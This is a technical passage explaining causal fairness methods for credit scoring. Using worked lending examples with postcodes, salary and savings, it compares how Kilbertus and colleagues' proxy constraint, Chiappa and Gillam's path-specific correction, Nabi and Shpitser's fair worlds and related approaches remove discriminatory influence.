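A bank that knew nothing about causal graphs might try a simpler correction. It could fit a line that predicts salary from postcode, subtract the prediction from each applicant's salary, and use only the remainder, X − E[X | P], where E[X | P] is the average salary of people with postcode score P. Researchers often use similar corrections to build fair representations, which are versions of the data that no longer carry information about a sensitive variable.

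In the example, the fitted line has a slope of 1, so the adjusted salary is X − P. But raising someone's postcode score by one unit raises their salary by only 0.5. The other 0.5 in the slope comes from race, which affects both postcode and salary. The bank therefore subtracts twice as much as the neighbourhood contributes. An applicant who moved to a wealthier neighbourhood would get a lower score, so the bank now discriminates through the postcode in the opposite direction.

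The bank can also correct too little. If race had the opposite direct effect on salary, with X = −A + 0.5P + N_X, the slope would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The bank would subtract nothing, so an intervention on the postcode would still change its scores.

Regressing out does equalise average scores across existing neighbourhoods, as the fourth column shows, which is what Calders and Verwer asked for. To do this, the bank also has to remove much of the direct effect of race on salary, because race and postcode are correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that treating the result as a fair version of X ignores the difference between removing the effect of a proxy and removing the effect of the protected attribute. Someone who objects to both effects might well prefer X − P to the constrained predictor, but would need an argument other than the one about proxies.

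To get the constraint right, the bank must estimate β, the direct effect of postcode P on salary X. DAGitty's *The Single-Door Criterion*, a tutorial for a causal graph tool, gives a condition under which a regression will do this. There must be a set of other variables that d-separates P and X once the arrow P → X is deleted from the graph, meaning that controlling for the set leaves no association between the two. If the set also contains no descendant of X, then a regression of X on P and that set has β as its coefficient on P.

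In the lending graph, race is such a set. Once the arrow P → X is gone, postcode and salary are associated only through their common cause A. Regressing salary on postcode and race together gives the required coefficient of 0.5 on postcode. The bank therefore needs race in its historical records to work out the constraint, even though the finished predictor uses only postcode and salary. Recording race would not be enough if some unmeasured factor, such as family wealth, also affected both postcode and salary. Kilbertus and colleagues say that estimating direct effects is hard and often requires instrumental variables. An instrument here would be something that affects where people live and can affect their salary only in that way.

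### Subtracting the causal effect

Theorem 2 of the paper generalises the correction. Suppose that the proxy's influence on X is additive and linear, so that X = g + μP, where g can depend in any way on root variables other than P. Then any predictor of the form

R = r(X − E[X | do(P)])

exhibits no proxy discrimination, whatever the function r.

E[X | do(P)] is the average salary if everyone lived in a neighbourhood with score P, and it equals μP plus a constant. Subtracting it from X leaves g minus that constant, which does not depend on P. Intervening on the postcode therefore cannot change the input to r or the score that r outputs.

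This is useful because r does not have to be linear. The bank can compute X − 0.5P for each applicant and pass the result to a decision tree or a neural network, as long as the model receives no other information that the postcode affects. The equation for X needs to be linear only in P.

The paper's supplement gives a partial converse to Theorem 2. It assumes again that P affects X additively and linearly, and also that the score is a smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing function of a sum to which P contributes linearly. Under these assumptions, every predictor that avoids proxy discrimination has the form given in the theorem.

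Corollary 1 gives a condition under which ordinary regression is enough. If the proxy blocks every directed path from its causes to X, then E[X | P] equals E[X | do(P)]. In the lending example, this would mean deleting the arrow A → X, so that employers paid everyone in the same neighbourhood equally and race affected salary only through where people live. The slope of salary on postcode would then be 0.5, and the bank could learn the correction from postcodes, salaries and past scores, without data on race. This is a strong assumption because it rules out any pay discrimination that does not operate through the neighbourhood.

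### Which models allow the influence to cancel

Proposition 2 applies to more than linear models, but it has two conditions. Let θ be the list of the predictor's parameters, which is (λ_P, λ_X) in the lending example. The first condition is that some choice of parameters, θ₀, makes the predictor ignore its first input, the proxy. For a linear predictor, any θ₀ whose first entry is zero works.

The second condition is that the model is expressible. After the analyst has substituted back to the root variables, p appears in several places, once directly and once for each feature that it affects. The model is expressible if one can collect all of these into the predictor's first input and still have a predictor of the same kind, with new parameters θ̃. In the lending example, the collected version is

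R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X (α_X A + N_X),

which is again a weighted sum of two inputs. Its parameters are θ̃ = (λ_P + λ_X β, λ_X), and its second input is α_X A + N_X instead of X. The general form of the non-discrimination constraint is θ̃ = θ₀. With θ₀ = (0, λ_X), this gives λ_P = −λ_X β.

Kilbertus and colleagues note that the choice of θ₀ strongly influences the constraint. The parameters (0, 0) also make a linear predictor ignore its first input, but requiring θ̃ = (0, 0) would force both weights to zero and give everyone the same score. That predictor would avoid proxy discrimination but be useless. Kilbertus and colleagues call the result of their procedure non-trivial because it can still use features that the proxy affects.

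Whether a causal model is expressible depends on the predictor as well as on how the variables are related. Suppose salary depends on the square of the postcode score, X = α_X A + βP² + N_X. A bank that uses a weighted sum of P and X cannot offset the squared term with a linear one, so it would have to stop using salary. If it adds P² as a third input with weight −λ_X β, the squared terms cancel.

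In his thesis, Kilbertus describes a non-linear case that also works, in which the proxy multiplies everything else by a non-zero amount. If each unit of postcode score P multiplied salaries by 1.65, the bank could divide each applicant's salary by 1.65^P. He contrasts this with a predictor in which the proxy enters through an expression such as sin(e^(X₁·P)), where X₁ is another feature. It is not clear how to neutralise that proxy by providing it as a separate input, because the effect of changing P depends on each person's X₁, and there is no overall term to subtract or factor to divide by.

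The same difficulty arises in much simpler models. Leave aside the direct effect of race and suppose that good neighbourhoods help some people more than others:

X = (0.5 + S)P + N_X

S is a personal trait that the bank does not observe, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. One unit of postcode score still raises salaries by 0.5 on average, so the bank uses R = X − 0.5P, which equals SP + N_X. If everyone lived in a neighbourhood with score p, the average of R would be 0 for every p, but its variance would be 1 + 0.25p², which is 1 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 2. If S and N_X are normally distributed and the bank lends to everyone with R above 1, it approves about 16% of people at p = 0 and 24% at p = 2.

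This bank exhibits proxy discrimination under Definition 3, but not under the weaker version in expectation. By Proposition 3, any predictor of the form λ(X − E[X | do(P)]) + c avoids proxy discrimination in expectation, even if P affects X nonlinearly or by different amounts for different people. By Corollary 2, the bank can replace E[X | do(P)] with E[X | P] when the proxy blocks all directed paths from its causes to X, as in Corollary 1. As the example shows, equal averages may still lead to unequal decisions when those decisions depend on a cut-off.

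A more flexible predictor could satisfy Definition 3 even here. The bank could give each applicant the rank that their salary would have if everyone lived in the applicant's neighbourhood. These ranks would have the same distribution in every neighbourhood, but an otherwise average applicant with a high S would still rank higher in a good neighbourhood than in a poor one. The proxy would therefore still influence individuals, which is the problem that Loftus and colleagues raised about comparing distributions.

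### Removing unresolved discrimination

The skeptic wants the reverse of what the procedure has done so far. Instead of cancelling the influence that passes through a chosen variable, the bank must cancel all the influence that does not. Let E be an applicant's salary, now labelled resolving, and let X be their savings. Savings depend on salary, and also directly on race, because some families have had less chance to pass on wealth. The equations have the same form and the same numbers as before:

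E = A + N_E

X = A + 0.5E + N_X

Y = X + E

Kilbertus and colleagues again begin with an intervention. They set each person's E to η, a random draw from the distribution of salaries in the whole population. This cuts the arrow from race to salary, so any influence of race that remains must be unresolved. For a predictor R = λ_E E + λ_X X, substituting back to the root variables gives

R = (λ_E + 0.5λ_X)η + λ_X A + λ_X N_X.

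Now the distribution must stay the same when A changes. The only term containing A is λ_X A, or λ_X α_X A in general, and no other term can cancel it. Unless race has no direct effect on savings, the constraint is λ_X = 0. The bank has to ignore savings and score people by salary alone. The best such predictor is R = 2E, with an error of 1.5.

That is more than the skeptic asked for. To remove the direct effect of race on savings, the bank also had to give up the part of race's influence that passes through salary, along A → E → X → R, which salary is supposed to justify. It also lost N_X, the differences in savings that have nothing to do with race or salary.

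If the bank can use race as an input, with weight λ_A, the coefficient on A becomes λ_A + λ_X α_X, and the constraint is

λ_A = −λ_X α_X.

The predictor is then λ_E E + λ_X (X − α_X A). In the example, X − A equals 0.5E + N_X, so the correction removes exactly the direct effect of race on savings. The best fit is R = 1.5E + X − A. In terms of the root variables, R = 2A + 2N_E + N_X and Y = 2.5A + 1.5N_E + N_X, so the error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, a third of the error without race. Salary's total influence on the score is 2, up from 1.5 in the officers' formula.

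Removing the two kinds of discrimination therefore requires different information. To cancel influence through a proxy, the predictor needs the proxy as an input. In the bank's case this is the postcode, which it has. To cancel influence that bypasses a resolving variable, the predictor needs the protected attribute A itself. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to A cannot remove unresolved discrimination without also removing resolved influences.

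The formula 1.5E + X − A requires asking applicants for their race at the time of the decision. If two applicants have equal salaries and equal savings, but one has A = +1 and the other has A = −1, the second scores 2 points higher. The justification is that someone with fewer family advantages must have saved more of their own salary to reach the same total. But the formula treats people with identical finances differently because of their race, so it would fail a check for direct discrimination.

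Definition 1 also rules out the predictor R = 1.5E + X − A, because it depends only on paths and the arrow A → R has no resolving variable on it. The word "potential" in Definition 2 allows for influences that cancel, but Definition 1 has no such qualification. The predictor R = 2E satisfies both Definition 1 and the condition on interventions, while 1.5E + X − A satisfies only the condition on interventions. Only a skeptic who cares about the net influence of race, and not about the existence of a path, can therefore accept the second predictor, which is more accurate.

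The need for A has a partial exception. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* derives a constraint for linear models with any number of features. For each feature, one adds up the effects of A along all paths that avoid the resolving variables and multiplies the sum by the feature's weight. These products and the weight on A must total zero. (The published equation subtracts the weight on A, but the accompanying proof implies that it should be added.) With two or more affected features, the products can cancel each other, so the constraint can hold even if the weight on A is zero.

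For example, suppose the bank also knows the value of the applicant's childhood home, X₂ = A + N₂, where N₂ has variance 1. The difference X − X₂ equals 0.5E + N_X − N₂, which race affects only through salary. The best predictor of this kind is 1.75E + 0.5(X − X₂), with an error of 1.0, between the 1.5 without race and the 0.5 with it. The bank avoids asking about race only by using the childhood home's value as a noisy measurement of it, and the formula counts a higher value against the applicant.

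*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* also extends the idea to non-linear models by changing the data before anyone fits a predictor. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, the method assigns her the education level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then assigns her the salary that has the same rank among men with her adjusted education as her actual salary has among women with her original education. Resolving variables keep their actual values. In the linear example, the adaptation amounts to replacing savings X with X − A.

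The method assumes that people would keep their rank if their gender were different, which no experiment could confirm. Even if this assumption is false, intervening on gender does not change the distribution of predictions when the resolving variables are held fixed. Adjusting a new applicant's data again requires knowing the protected attribute.

Lenders usually avoid that. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes a correction that uses the protected attribute only during training. Sharma calls a feature a proxy if membership of a protected group is sufficiently concentrated at some of its values. For instance, a very long credit history may reveal that an applicant is old. A second model learns to correct the feature using the applicant's non-proxy features, so that it reveals less about group membership but still helps to predict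 the outcome. This solves a different problem from the one in the 2017 paper, because it uses no causal graph and limits what a feature reveals about the group, whatever the reason for the association. It does not separate influence that a resolving variable excuses from other influence.

### Approximate constraints and partly known graphs

Kilbertus and colleagues state the main limitations of their approach. It assumes that one can construct a valid causal graph, and removing proxy discrimination also depends on the functional form of the equations. Even with the right graph, the bank needs the right coefficients. In the first example, a bank would get the predictor X − P if it believed that β was 1 instead of 0.5. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

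Later researchers have relaxed some of these requirements, mostly by replacing the exact constraint with a penalty. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, fit a predictor by minimising its prediction error plus a multiple of the difference between the distributions of its predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Both interventions also fix the "admissible" features, which correspond to resolving variables. Increasing the multiple moves the predictor from the unconstrained fit towards satisfying the exact constraint.

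In the postcode example, the most accurate predictor whose score changes by s when p rises by one unit has an error of 1.5(1.5 − s)². Removing the influence completely (s = 0) gives an error of 3.375, as before. Halving the influence from 1.5 to 0.75 gives an error of 0.84, a quarter as large. If the bank simply leaves the postcode out, an influence of 0.79 remains and the error is 0.86. A bank that accepts this much influence can do slightly better by using the postcode, which lowers the error to 0.77.

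A penalty also makes it easier to work with an incomplete graph. Data often determine the direction of some arrows but not others. Zuo and colleagues work out when such a partly directed graph is enough to calculate the interventional distributions. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups variables into clusters and infers only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. Each way of completing the graph gives a set of variables to control for, just as the analyst controlled for race when estimating β. The method calculates the unfairness using each set and penalises the largest value. It still assumes that no unobserved variable affects two of the features. In both methods, the predictor takes the protected attribute as an input.

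Chikahara tested this on simulated data, where the true equations are known, initially with no admissible features. In 20 linear datasets with 15 variables each, the penalty reduced the average unfairness from 0.259 to 0.060 and increased the root mean squared error from 0.523 to 0.643. Leaving out the protected attributes gave an unfairness of 0.071 and an error of 0.774. The two approaches differ little in unfairness compared with the variation between datasets, so the penalty's clearer advantage is in accuracy.

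On a German credit dataset, the penalty reduced unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 with almost no loss of accuracy. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.762 to 0.760. But nobody knows the true causal graph for these borrowers. Chikahara measured unfairness using a graph from earlier papers, so the measurement may be wrong if that graph is wrong.

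Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, need no causal graph from the user. They trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, they generated biased outcomes, then deleted the arrows leaving the protected attribute and generated fair outcomes. The network learned to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data. A user only has to identify the protected attribute, which must be binary and have no causes of its own.

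Robertson and colleagues remove the whole effect of A, with no exemption for resolving variables and no special treatment of proxies. A graph is least necessary for this task, at least when comparing groups. If nothing causes A, intervening on it is equivalent to conditioning on it, so the data already determine its total effect on each group's scores. Dividing that total into a part the bank may keep and a part it must cancel requires a graph or equivalent assumptions.

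## Does fitting under the constraint give a single answer?

When a postcode affects several features, many combinations of weights satisfy the non-discrimination constraint, and the bank chooses one in the fitting step. One possible objection is that fitting may not produce a single predictor, so two banks could apply the same procedure to the same data and give the same applicant different scores. In this general form, the objection follows from the algebra. No critic seems to have published it, although several authors have raised parts of it.

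The objection covers three possibilities. Several sets of weights may give the same predictions. Constraints that seem to remove the same unfairness may lead to different predictions. And the problem may have several local optima, which are solutions better than any others nearby, so an algorithm may stop at a poor one.

### One linear constraint gives one set of predictions

Suppose that the bank has settled on a constraint, uses a linear predictor and measures accuracy by mean squared error. The best predictions are then unique. To see why, imagine two predictors, R₁ and R₂, that satisfy the constraint and share the lowest possible error but give some people different scores. Their average also satisfies the constraint, because the constraint is a linear equation in the weights. For a person with label y, the squared error of the average is

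((R₁ + R₂)/2 − y)² = ½(R₁ − y)² + ½(R₂ − y)² − ¼(R₁ − R₂)².

The last term lowers the error whenever the two scores differ. The average would therefore have a lower error than either score alone, which contradicts the assumption that both predictors had the lowest error.

The weights are unique too, unless the inputs are collinear, meaning that one of them is an exact linear combination of the others. Suppose that N measures how thrifty an applicant is, and that a good neighbourhood raises both savings and spending:

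X₁ = P + N (savings)

X₂ = P − N (spending)

The constraint is λ_P + λ₁ + λ₂ = 0. Because X₁ + X₂ = 2P, the bank can write the score R = N in many ways, three of which are below. The last column shows how much the score would change with the postcode if neighbourhood later affected savings more strongly, so that X₁ = 1.5P + N, and the bank kept its old weights.

| Weights on P, X₁, X₂ | Score today | Effect of postcode after the change |
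|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, 0 | N | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, −1 | N | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, −0.5 | N | 0.25 |

The choice among the three formulas affects no applicant today. It matters when the bank has to explain a decision because, depending on the formula, a good neighbourhood appears to count against the applicant, count in their favour, or not be used at all. It also matters when the population drifts, since two of the three formulas then start to discriminate through the postcode. Software that breaks the tie by choosing the smallest sum of squared weights would pick the third formula, but rescaling the features could change its choice. Exact collinearity is rare, but nearly collinear features cause a similar problem because small differences between samples can produce large differences in the weights.

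Kilbertus and colleagues come closest to the objection when they remark that the constraint depends strongly on θ₀, the parameters that make the predictor ignore the proxy. For linear predictors, the natural choice is the one in the lending example, which fixes only the proxy's weight, because further requirements can raise the error but never lower it. If the bank also required a weight of 1 for salary, the error in the earlier example with postcode and salary would rise from 3.375 to 4.5. The skeptic has less guidance, because Kilbertus and colleagues say that if the predictor cannot use the protected attribute, a suitable θ₀ may exist but they have no principled way to construct it.

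The averaging argument also fails for non-linear predictors, because the average of two predictors that satisfy Definition 3 need not satisfy it. Suppose half of all applicants live in good neighbourhoods and half in poor ones. N is now the length of an applicant's credit history relative to the average, normally distributed and unaffected by neighbourhood. Past loan officers rewarded a long history in good neighbourhoods (Y = N) and ignored it in poor ones (Y = 0). The most accurate predictor that satisfies Definition 3 gives people in good neighbourhoods a score of N/2. Scores in poor neighbourhoods must have the same distribution, but the error doesn't depend on who gets which score, because every label there is 0. The bank could therefore score people in poor neighbourhoods as N/2 or as −N/2, which gives the person with the longest history the lowest score. The individual variant of the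 criterion, which compares people with the same features, rules out −N/2.

Even when one predictor is best, others may be almost as good. Suppose that correcting two features for the postcode leaves N₁ and N₂, which are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and that two banks want to predict N₁ + N₂. Each can explain 95% of the variation by collecting either feature alone. If one bank collects only the first feature, the other collects only the second, and each approves the better-scoring half of applicants, they make opposite decisions on 14% of people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Neither bank discriminates through the postcode, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

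### Path-specific effects

Choosing between constraints is a more serious problem, because it changes people's scores even with unlimited data. Much of the literature on this choice uses path-specific effects. To calculate one, we set A to some value along the chosen paths and to a baseline value along all the others. We then compare the average outcome with the average when A has the baseline value everywhere. In a linear model, the result is the sum of the influences along the chosen paths.

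In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along causal paths that people judge unacceptable. In their example, an agency hires construction workers, and an applicant's gender affects how many children they have and how they perform on a strength test. The agency should not let gender influence its decision directly or through the number of children, but it may use the test.

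Judging paths is more precise than labelling variables, but data cannot always determine the effect along a chosen path. Suppose someone objects to a bank's direct use of the postcode but accepts the influence of neighbourhood on salary. To separate the two, we would have to know what would happen if an applicant had the postcode they would have had as a white person on one path, and the postcode they would have had as a non-white person on the other. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, explain that a variable in this position, known as a recanting witness, makes the effect impossible to determine from data without further assumptions. Assuming linearity would solve the problem.

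### Three fair scores for the same applicant

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use a linear model to compare ways of removing a path-specific effect. A simplified version leaves out a common cause and one acceptable path:

M = A + N_M

L = M + N_L

Y = A + M + L + N_Y

Let A be 1 for white applicants and 0 for non-white ones, M a postcode score and L a salary. The noise terms have mean 0. Suppose the direct influence of race and all its influence through the postcode are unfair. The paths A → Y, A → M → Y and A → M → L → Y each contribute 1, so the unfair effect is 3.

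A white applicant with m = 2 and l = 3 gets an unconstrained prediction of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. This applicant's noise terms, N_M and N_L, both equal 1. A counterfactual twin with the same noise terms but a = 0 would have m = 1 and l = 2, and get a prediction of 3.

One way to remove this difference is to delete the arrows A → Y and A → M from the model. The applicant's actual postcode and salary still reflect the influence of race, so we have to replace them with their averages in the altered model, which are both 0. The bank knows nothing else about the applicants, so everyone gets a score of 0.

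The 2017 constraint treats the postcode as a proxy. The bank drops race and gives the postcode a weight of −1 to cancel its influence through salary. The score is then L − M, which is 1 for this applicant.

Chiappa and Gillam instead subtract the unfair effect from the prediction. This changes the weight on race from 1 to 1 − 3 = −2, so the score is M + L − 2A, or 3 for this applicant.

The table adds another applicant, who is non-white and has m = 0 and l = 2. The last column gives the mean squared error of each formula after adding the best constant to it, assuming that half of applicants are white and that N_M and N_L have variance 1. This leaves out the error from N_Y, which nobody can predict.

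| Method | Formula | First applicant | Twin | Other applicant | Change under do(M) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | A + M + L | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Delete arrows and average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 2017 constraint | L − M | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Subtract the effect | M + L − 2A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

All three fair methods treat the first applicant and the twin alike, so counterfactual fairness cannot be used to choose among the methods. The 2017 constraint ranks the other applicant above the first, but subtracting the effect reverses that order, so the methods differ in more than scale. If the bank has only one loan to give, who gets it depends on the method.

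### Does the 2017 constraint discard too much?

Chiappa and Gillam consider the 2017 constraint suboptimal because it cancels all of M out of the prediction, including information unrelated to the protected attribute. They are right about the algebra in the example, where L − M equals N_L and so omits N_M, the part of the postcode score that race does not explain. Their own score, 2N_M + N_L, keeps N_M.

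Whether this is a flaw depends on what the bank is trying to remove. Definition 3 prohibits any influence of the proxy, so a white applicant who moves to a poorer neighbourhood keeps the same score under the 2017 constraint. Under Chiappa and Gillam's correction, the applicant's score falls by 2 for each unit of M. The correction removes the influence of race through the postcode but leaves proxy discrimination in place. Someone who thinks lenders should not consider neighbourhoods at all should prefer the constraint, while someone who objects only to the racial part of the difference between neighbourhoods should prefer the correction, which is also much more accurate here.

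Chiappa and Gillam also object that constraining a model's parameters distorts its description of how the data arose. They leave the fitted model unchanged and correct the applicant's data instead. They use the three-step calculation for counterfactual fairness, but set A to a baseline only along the unfair arrows.

The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. The first applicant gets 3 with non-white applicants as the baseline and 6 with white applicants as the baseline, because the switch adds 3 to everyone's score. The ranking stays the same, but a bank that lends to everyone above 4 would reject this applicant under the first baseline and approve them under the second. Adding 1.5 to the first version's scores, halfway between the two, minimises squared error.

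In non-linear models, Chiappa and Gillam represent the noise terms by hidden variables, which a neural network estimates. If the model is wrong, the estimates can include some of the influence of A, which they are supposed to exclude. Training therefore penalises differences between groups in the distribution of these variables.

In one test, Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data to add direct discrimination against women. Predictions from department and sex were 71.6% accurate, and predictions from department alone were 67.9% accurate. Their method reached 67.1%, so it lost little of the information it was meant to keep. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the corrected and uncorrected predictions were both 76% accurate.

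The results on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for 48,842 people, were less stable. The task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 while removing the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Accuracy after the correction was 80.2% after 8,000 training steps, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000. Chiappa and Gillam describe the last figure as no better than a dummy classifier. The graph and the fairness criterion stayed the same, so the predictions also depended on when the analyst stopped training. The corrected model may also still use the part of marital status that sex does not explain, and an employer or lender may have other reasons to ignore that part.

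Loftus and colleagues raise a different doubt, that it is not obvious in what sense the correction is optimal. In the example above, the correction has the lowest squared error of any linear predictor that removes the effect of race, apart from the constant. This is no longer true when race also acts along an acceptable path. In the earlier example with savings and salary, where salary was resolving, the correction would give the score E + X − A, with an error of 1. The best fit under the constraint was 1.5E + X − A, with an error of 0.5. Its error is lower because it gives more weight to salary, the kind of distortion that Chiappa and Gillam wanted to avoid.

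### Fitting a fair version of the world

Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a probability distribution over all the variables in which the unfair effect is zero or lies within a tolerable range. Among the distributions that qualify, they choose the one closest to the real world by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In practice, they maximise the likelihood (the probability that the model assigns to the data) subject to a constraint on the unfair effect.

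The model describes the fair world, but a new applicant's data come from the real one. Nabi and Shpitser write that there is "no unique way" to specify what the applicant's data would be in the fair world, so they average over the possible values of the affected variables, as in the example where everyone got 0. Their remark is probably the closest published statement of the non-uniqueness objection, and it is about their own method.

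*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* avoids the averaging by assuming that people would have the same rank in the other group as in their own. In the lending example, postcode scores centre on 1 for white applicants and 0 for non-white applicants, so a white applicant who scores 2 would have scored 1 if they were non-white. But this assumption can't be tested. If the noise is symmetric, reversing everyone's rank would match the two groups' distributions equally well and give this applicant a score of −1.

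Averaging can reduce accuracy substantially. On the Adult data, Nabi and Shpitser's accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, which is below the 74% that Chiappa and Gillam compare to a dummy classifier. Leaving out sex gave 42%, worse than a coin toss, so it is not a useful benchmark. On records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending, accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 66.4%. There, Nabi and Shpitser objected only to the direct effect of race and accepted its influence through prior convictions, and their method of estimating the effect did not require averaging over convictions.

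Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, show how much such technical choices affect the results. They simulated 5,000 people and reduced the direct effect of A from 2.19 to between −0.05 and 0.05. They estimated this effect with four methods, all of which converge on the true value as the sample grows. The methods differ in which parts of the data distribution they constrain, and therefore in what they average out. M is a variable between A and Y.

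| Models used to estimate the effect | Averaged out | KL divergence from the real world | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and M | M | 0.395 | 3.46 |
| A and M | A and M | 0.101 | 5.01 |
| A and Y | A | 0.240 | 2.80 |
| A, M and Y | A and M | 0.082 | 4.87 |

The unconstrained error was 1.00. All four fair worlds satisfy the same constraint, but the error of the worst is nearly twice that of the best. The fair world closest to the real one has the second-highest error. This supports Loftus and colleagues' complaint that Nabi and Shpitser's procedure need not be clearly related to the loss one cares about when predicting Y. The complaint does not apply to the 2017 procedure, which minimises the prediction error directly among the predictors that satisfy the constraint.

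### Local optima

Fitting a whole fair world can also produce several local optima, because the unfair effect contains products of parameters that the algorithm is free to change. Suppose that C is an applicant's age, and that race affects the outcome only through the postcode:

M = uA + C + N_M

Y = wM + N_Y

The true values of u and w are both 1, and the effect of race is their product. To make this effect zero, the algorithm must set either u or w to zero. The choices (u, w) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) does not, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The set of permitted parameters is therefore not convex, so the averaging argument fails.

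Suppose the noise is normally distributed, A, C and N_M each have variance 1, and N_Y has variance 3. Setting u to zero doubles the unexplained variance of the postcode from 1 to 2, and setting w to zero doubles that of Y from 3 to 6, so the two models have the same likelihood. After averaging out the postcode, the first model gives each applicant a score equal to C, and the second gives everyone 0. If N_Y had a smaller variance, the first model would fit better, but an algorithm that started near the second could stay there. Nabi and colleagues warn that software for these problems does not always find good local optima.

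The 2017 procedure avoids this problem because the analyst estimates the causal coefficients first and then holds them fixed. The constraint λ_P = −λ_X β also contains a product, but β is already known when the bank fits its weights.

Nabi and Shpitser had suggested rewriting the likelihood so that the unfair effect appears as a single parameter, and left this as an open problem. Nabi and colleagues solved it for effects that include the direct path from A to Y. In the example with three fair scores, the rewritten regression is

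Y = M + L − 2A + wA + N_Y,

where w now stands for the whole unfair effect, 3. Setting w to zero leaves M + L − 2A, the formula that Chiappa and Gillam reached by subtraction. If the analyst has already estimated how race affects postcode and salary, the remaining step is an ordinary regression of Y on M − A and L − A, which has one solution. With half of applicants white, it also supplies the constant of 1.5.

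In a second simulation, this change alone reduced the error only slightly, from 3.50 to 3.38, because Nabi and colleagues still averaged over M. The error fell to 1.17 when they also constrained the distribution of background features and trained on past and new applicants together. But the bank then has to refit the model whenever someone new applies, so an applicant's score can depend on who else has applied. Nabi and colleagues also argue that their approach is better than Chiappa and Gillam's because their rewriting assumes only the causal graph, whereas assumptions about hidden variables are hard to verify.

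### The most accurate predictor under a constraint on the average

Nabi and Benkeser return to minimising the prediction error directly, and they allow any function of the inputs. When the error is squared and the constraint sets a path-specific effect to zero, they find an explicit formula for the best fair predictor:

R*(z) = R₀(z) − Θ · D(z)/V

R₀ is the best unconstrained predictor, z is the person's data, and Θ is R₀'s unfair effect. D(z) measures how strongly the unfair effect depends on the prediction for people with data z, and V is the average of D². The formula makes the largest changes to the predictions that most affect Θ. The mean squared difference between R* and R₀ is Θ²/V. The solution is unique because this constraint, unlike Definition 3, is linear in the predictions.

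In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, a background variable x is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 and influences both A and the outcome. The probability that A = 1 is σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, and the best unconstrained prediction is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75A. The whole effect of A, 0.75, is unfair. Scoring everybody as if A were 0 would remove this effect, but Nabi and Benkeser point out that it makes predictions too low on average and is less accurate than their formula.

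The solution of Kilbertus and colleagues has a drawback that shows up in a numerical example. The table compares four predictors for which the average effect of A is zero. The gap is how much higher a person's score would be with A = 1 than with A = 0 at the same x.

| Predictor | Gap at x = 0 | Gap at x = −2 or 2 | Mean squared difference from R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score everyone as if A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.281 |
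| The same, plus 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Best predictor that uses only x | 0 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Nabi and Benkeser's formula | 0.22 | −0.52 | 0.100 |

The formula gives the most accurate predictions, but it favours people with A = 1 near the middle of the range and penalises them at the ends. The constraint restricts only the average effect of A, and these differences cancel in the average. A bank could instead require equal treatment at every x, which here would reduce accuracy very little. The best predictor that uses only x is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75σ(x), where the last term uses x as a stand-in for the missing attribute. In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019) use the term "induced discrimination" for such a change in the influence of a feature associated with the attribute. A constraint on the average effect of A does not rule it out.

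## What happens to other features and to accuracy when the influence is removed?

In the postcode and salary example, the loan officers gave salary a weight of 1, but the constrained predictor gives it 1.75. In the savings example, where salary is the resolving variable, its weight rises from 1 to 1.5. The weights rise because the bank is still fitting its predictor to the officers' old decisions, not because either constraint concerns how much salary should matter.

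The officers' score was Y = X + P, where X is salary and P is the postcode score. Separating out the part of salary that does not come from the neighbourhood gives

Y = (X − 0.5P) + 1.5P.

Under the constraint, the bank may use only the part in brackets. But race affects both parts, because it influences pay directly and also where people live. If one applicant's adjusted salary, X − 0.5P, is one unit higher than another's, their postcode score is on average 0.5 higher, so least squares adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the weight on salary. In the savings example, the officers' score is E + (X − A) + A, and the bank has to drop the last term. When salary E is one unit higher, A is on average 0.5 higher, so the weight on salary rises by 0.5.

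If the officers had scored people by X − 0.5P alone, the fit would have returned a weight of 1. The extra 0.75 reproduces, as far as possible, the neighbourhood's effect on their decisions. The arithmetic would be the same if Y recorded actual repayment and the neighbourhood really affected it. The extra weight would then help predict repayment rather than reproduce the officers' prejudice, but salary would still be standing in for the neighbourhood.

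The constraint removes the influence of the neighbourhood, but it also increases the influence of race along A → X → R from 1 to 1.75. Definition 3 permits this increase because it concerns only interventions on the proxy.

### Induced discrimination

Grabowicz and colleagues define such induced discrimination formally. Their definition uses the controlled direct effect (CDE) of a feature, which is how much the average decision changes when one sets the feature to a different value and holds race and all other features fixed. Suppose that a decision process Y is free of discrimination and someone transforms it into a new process R. The transformation induces discrimination via a feature if, for some race a and some values x and x′,

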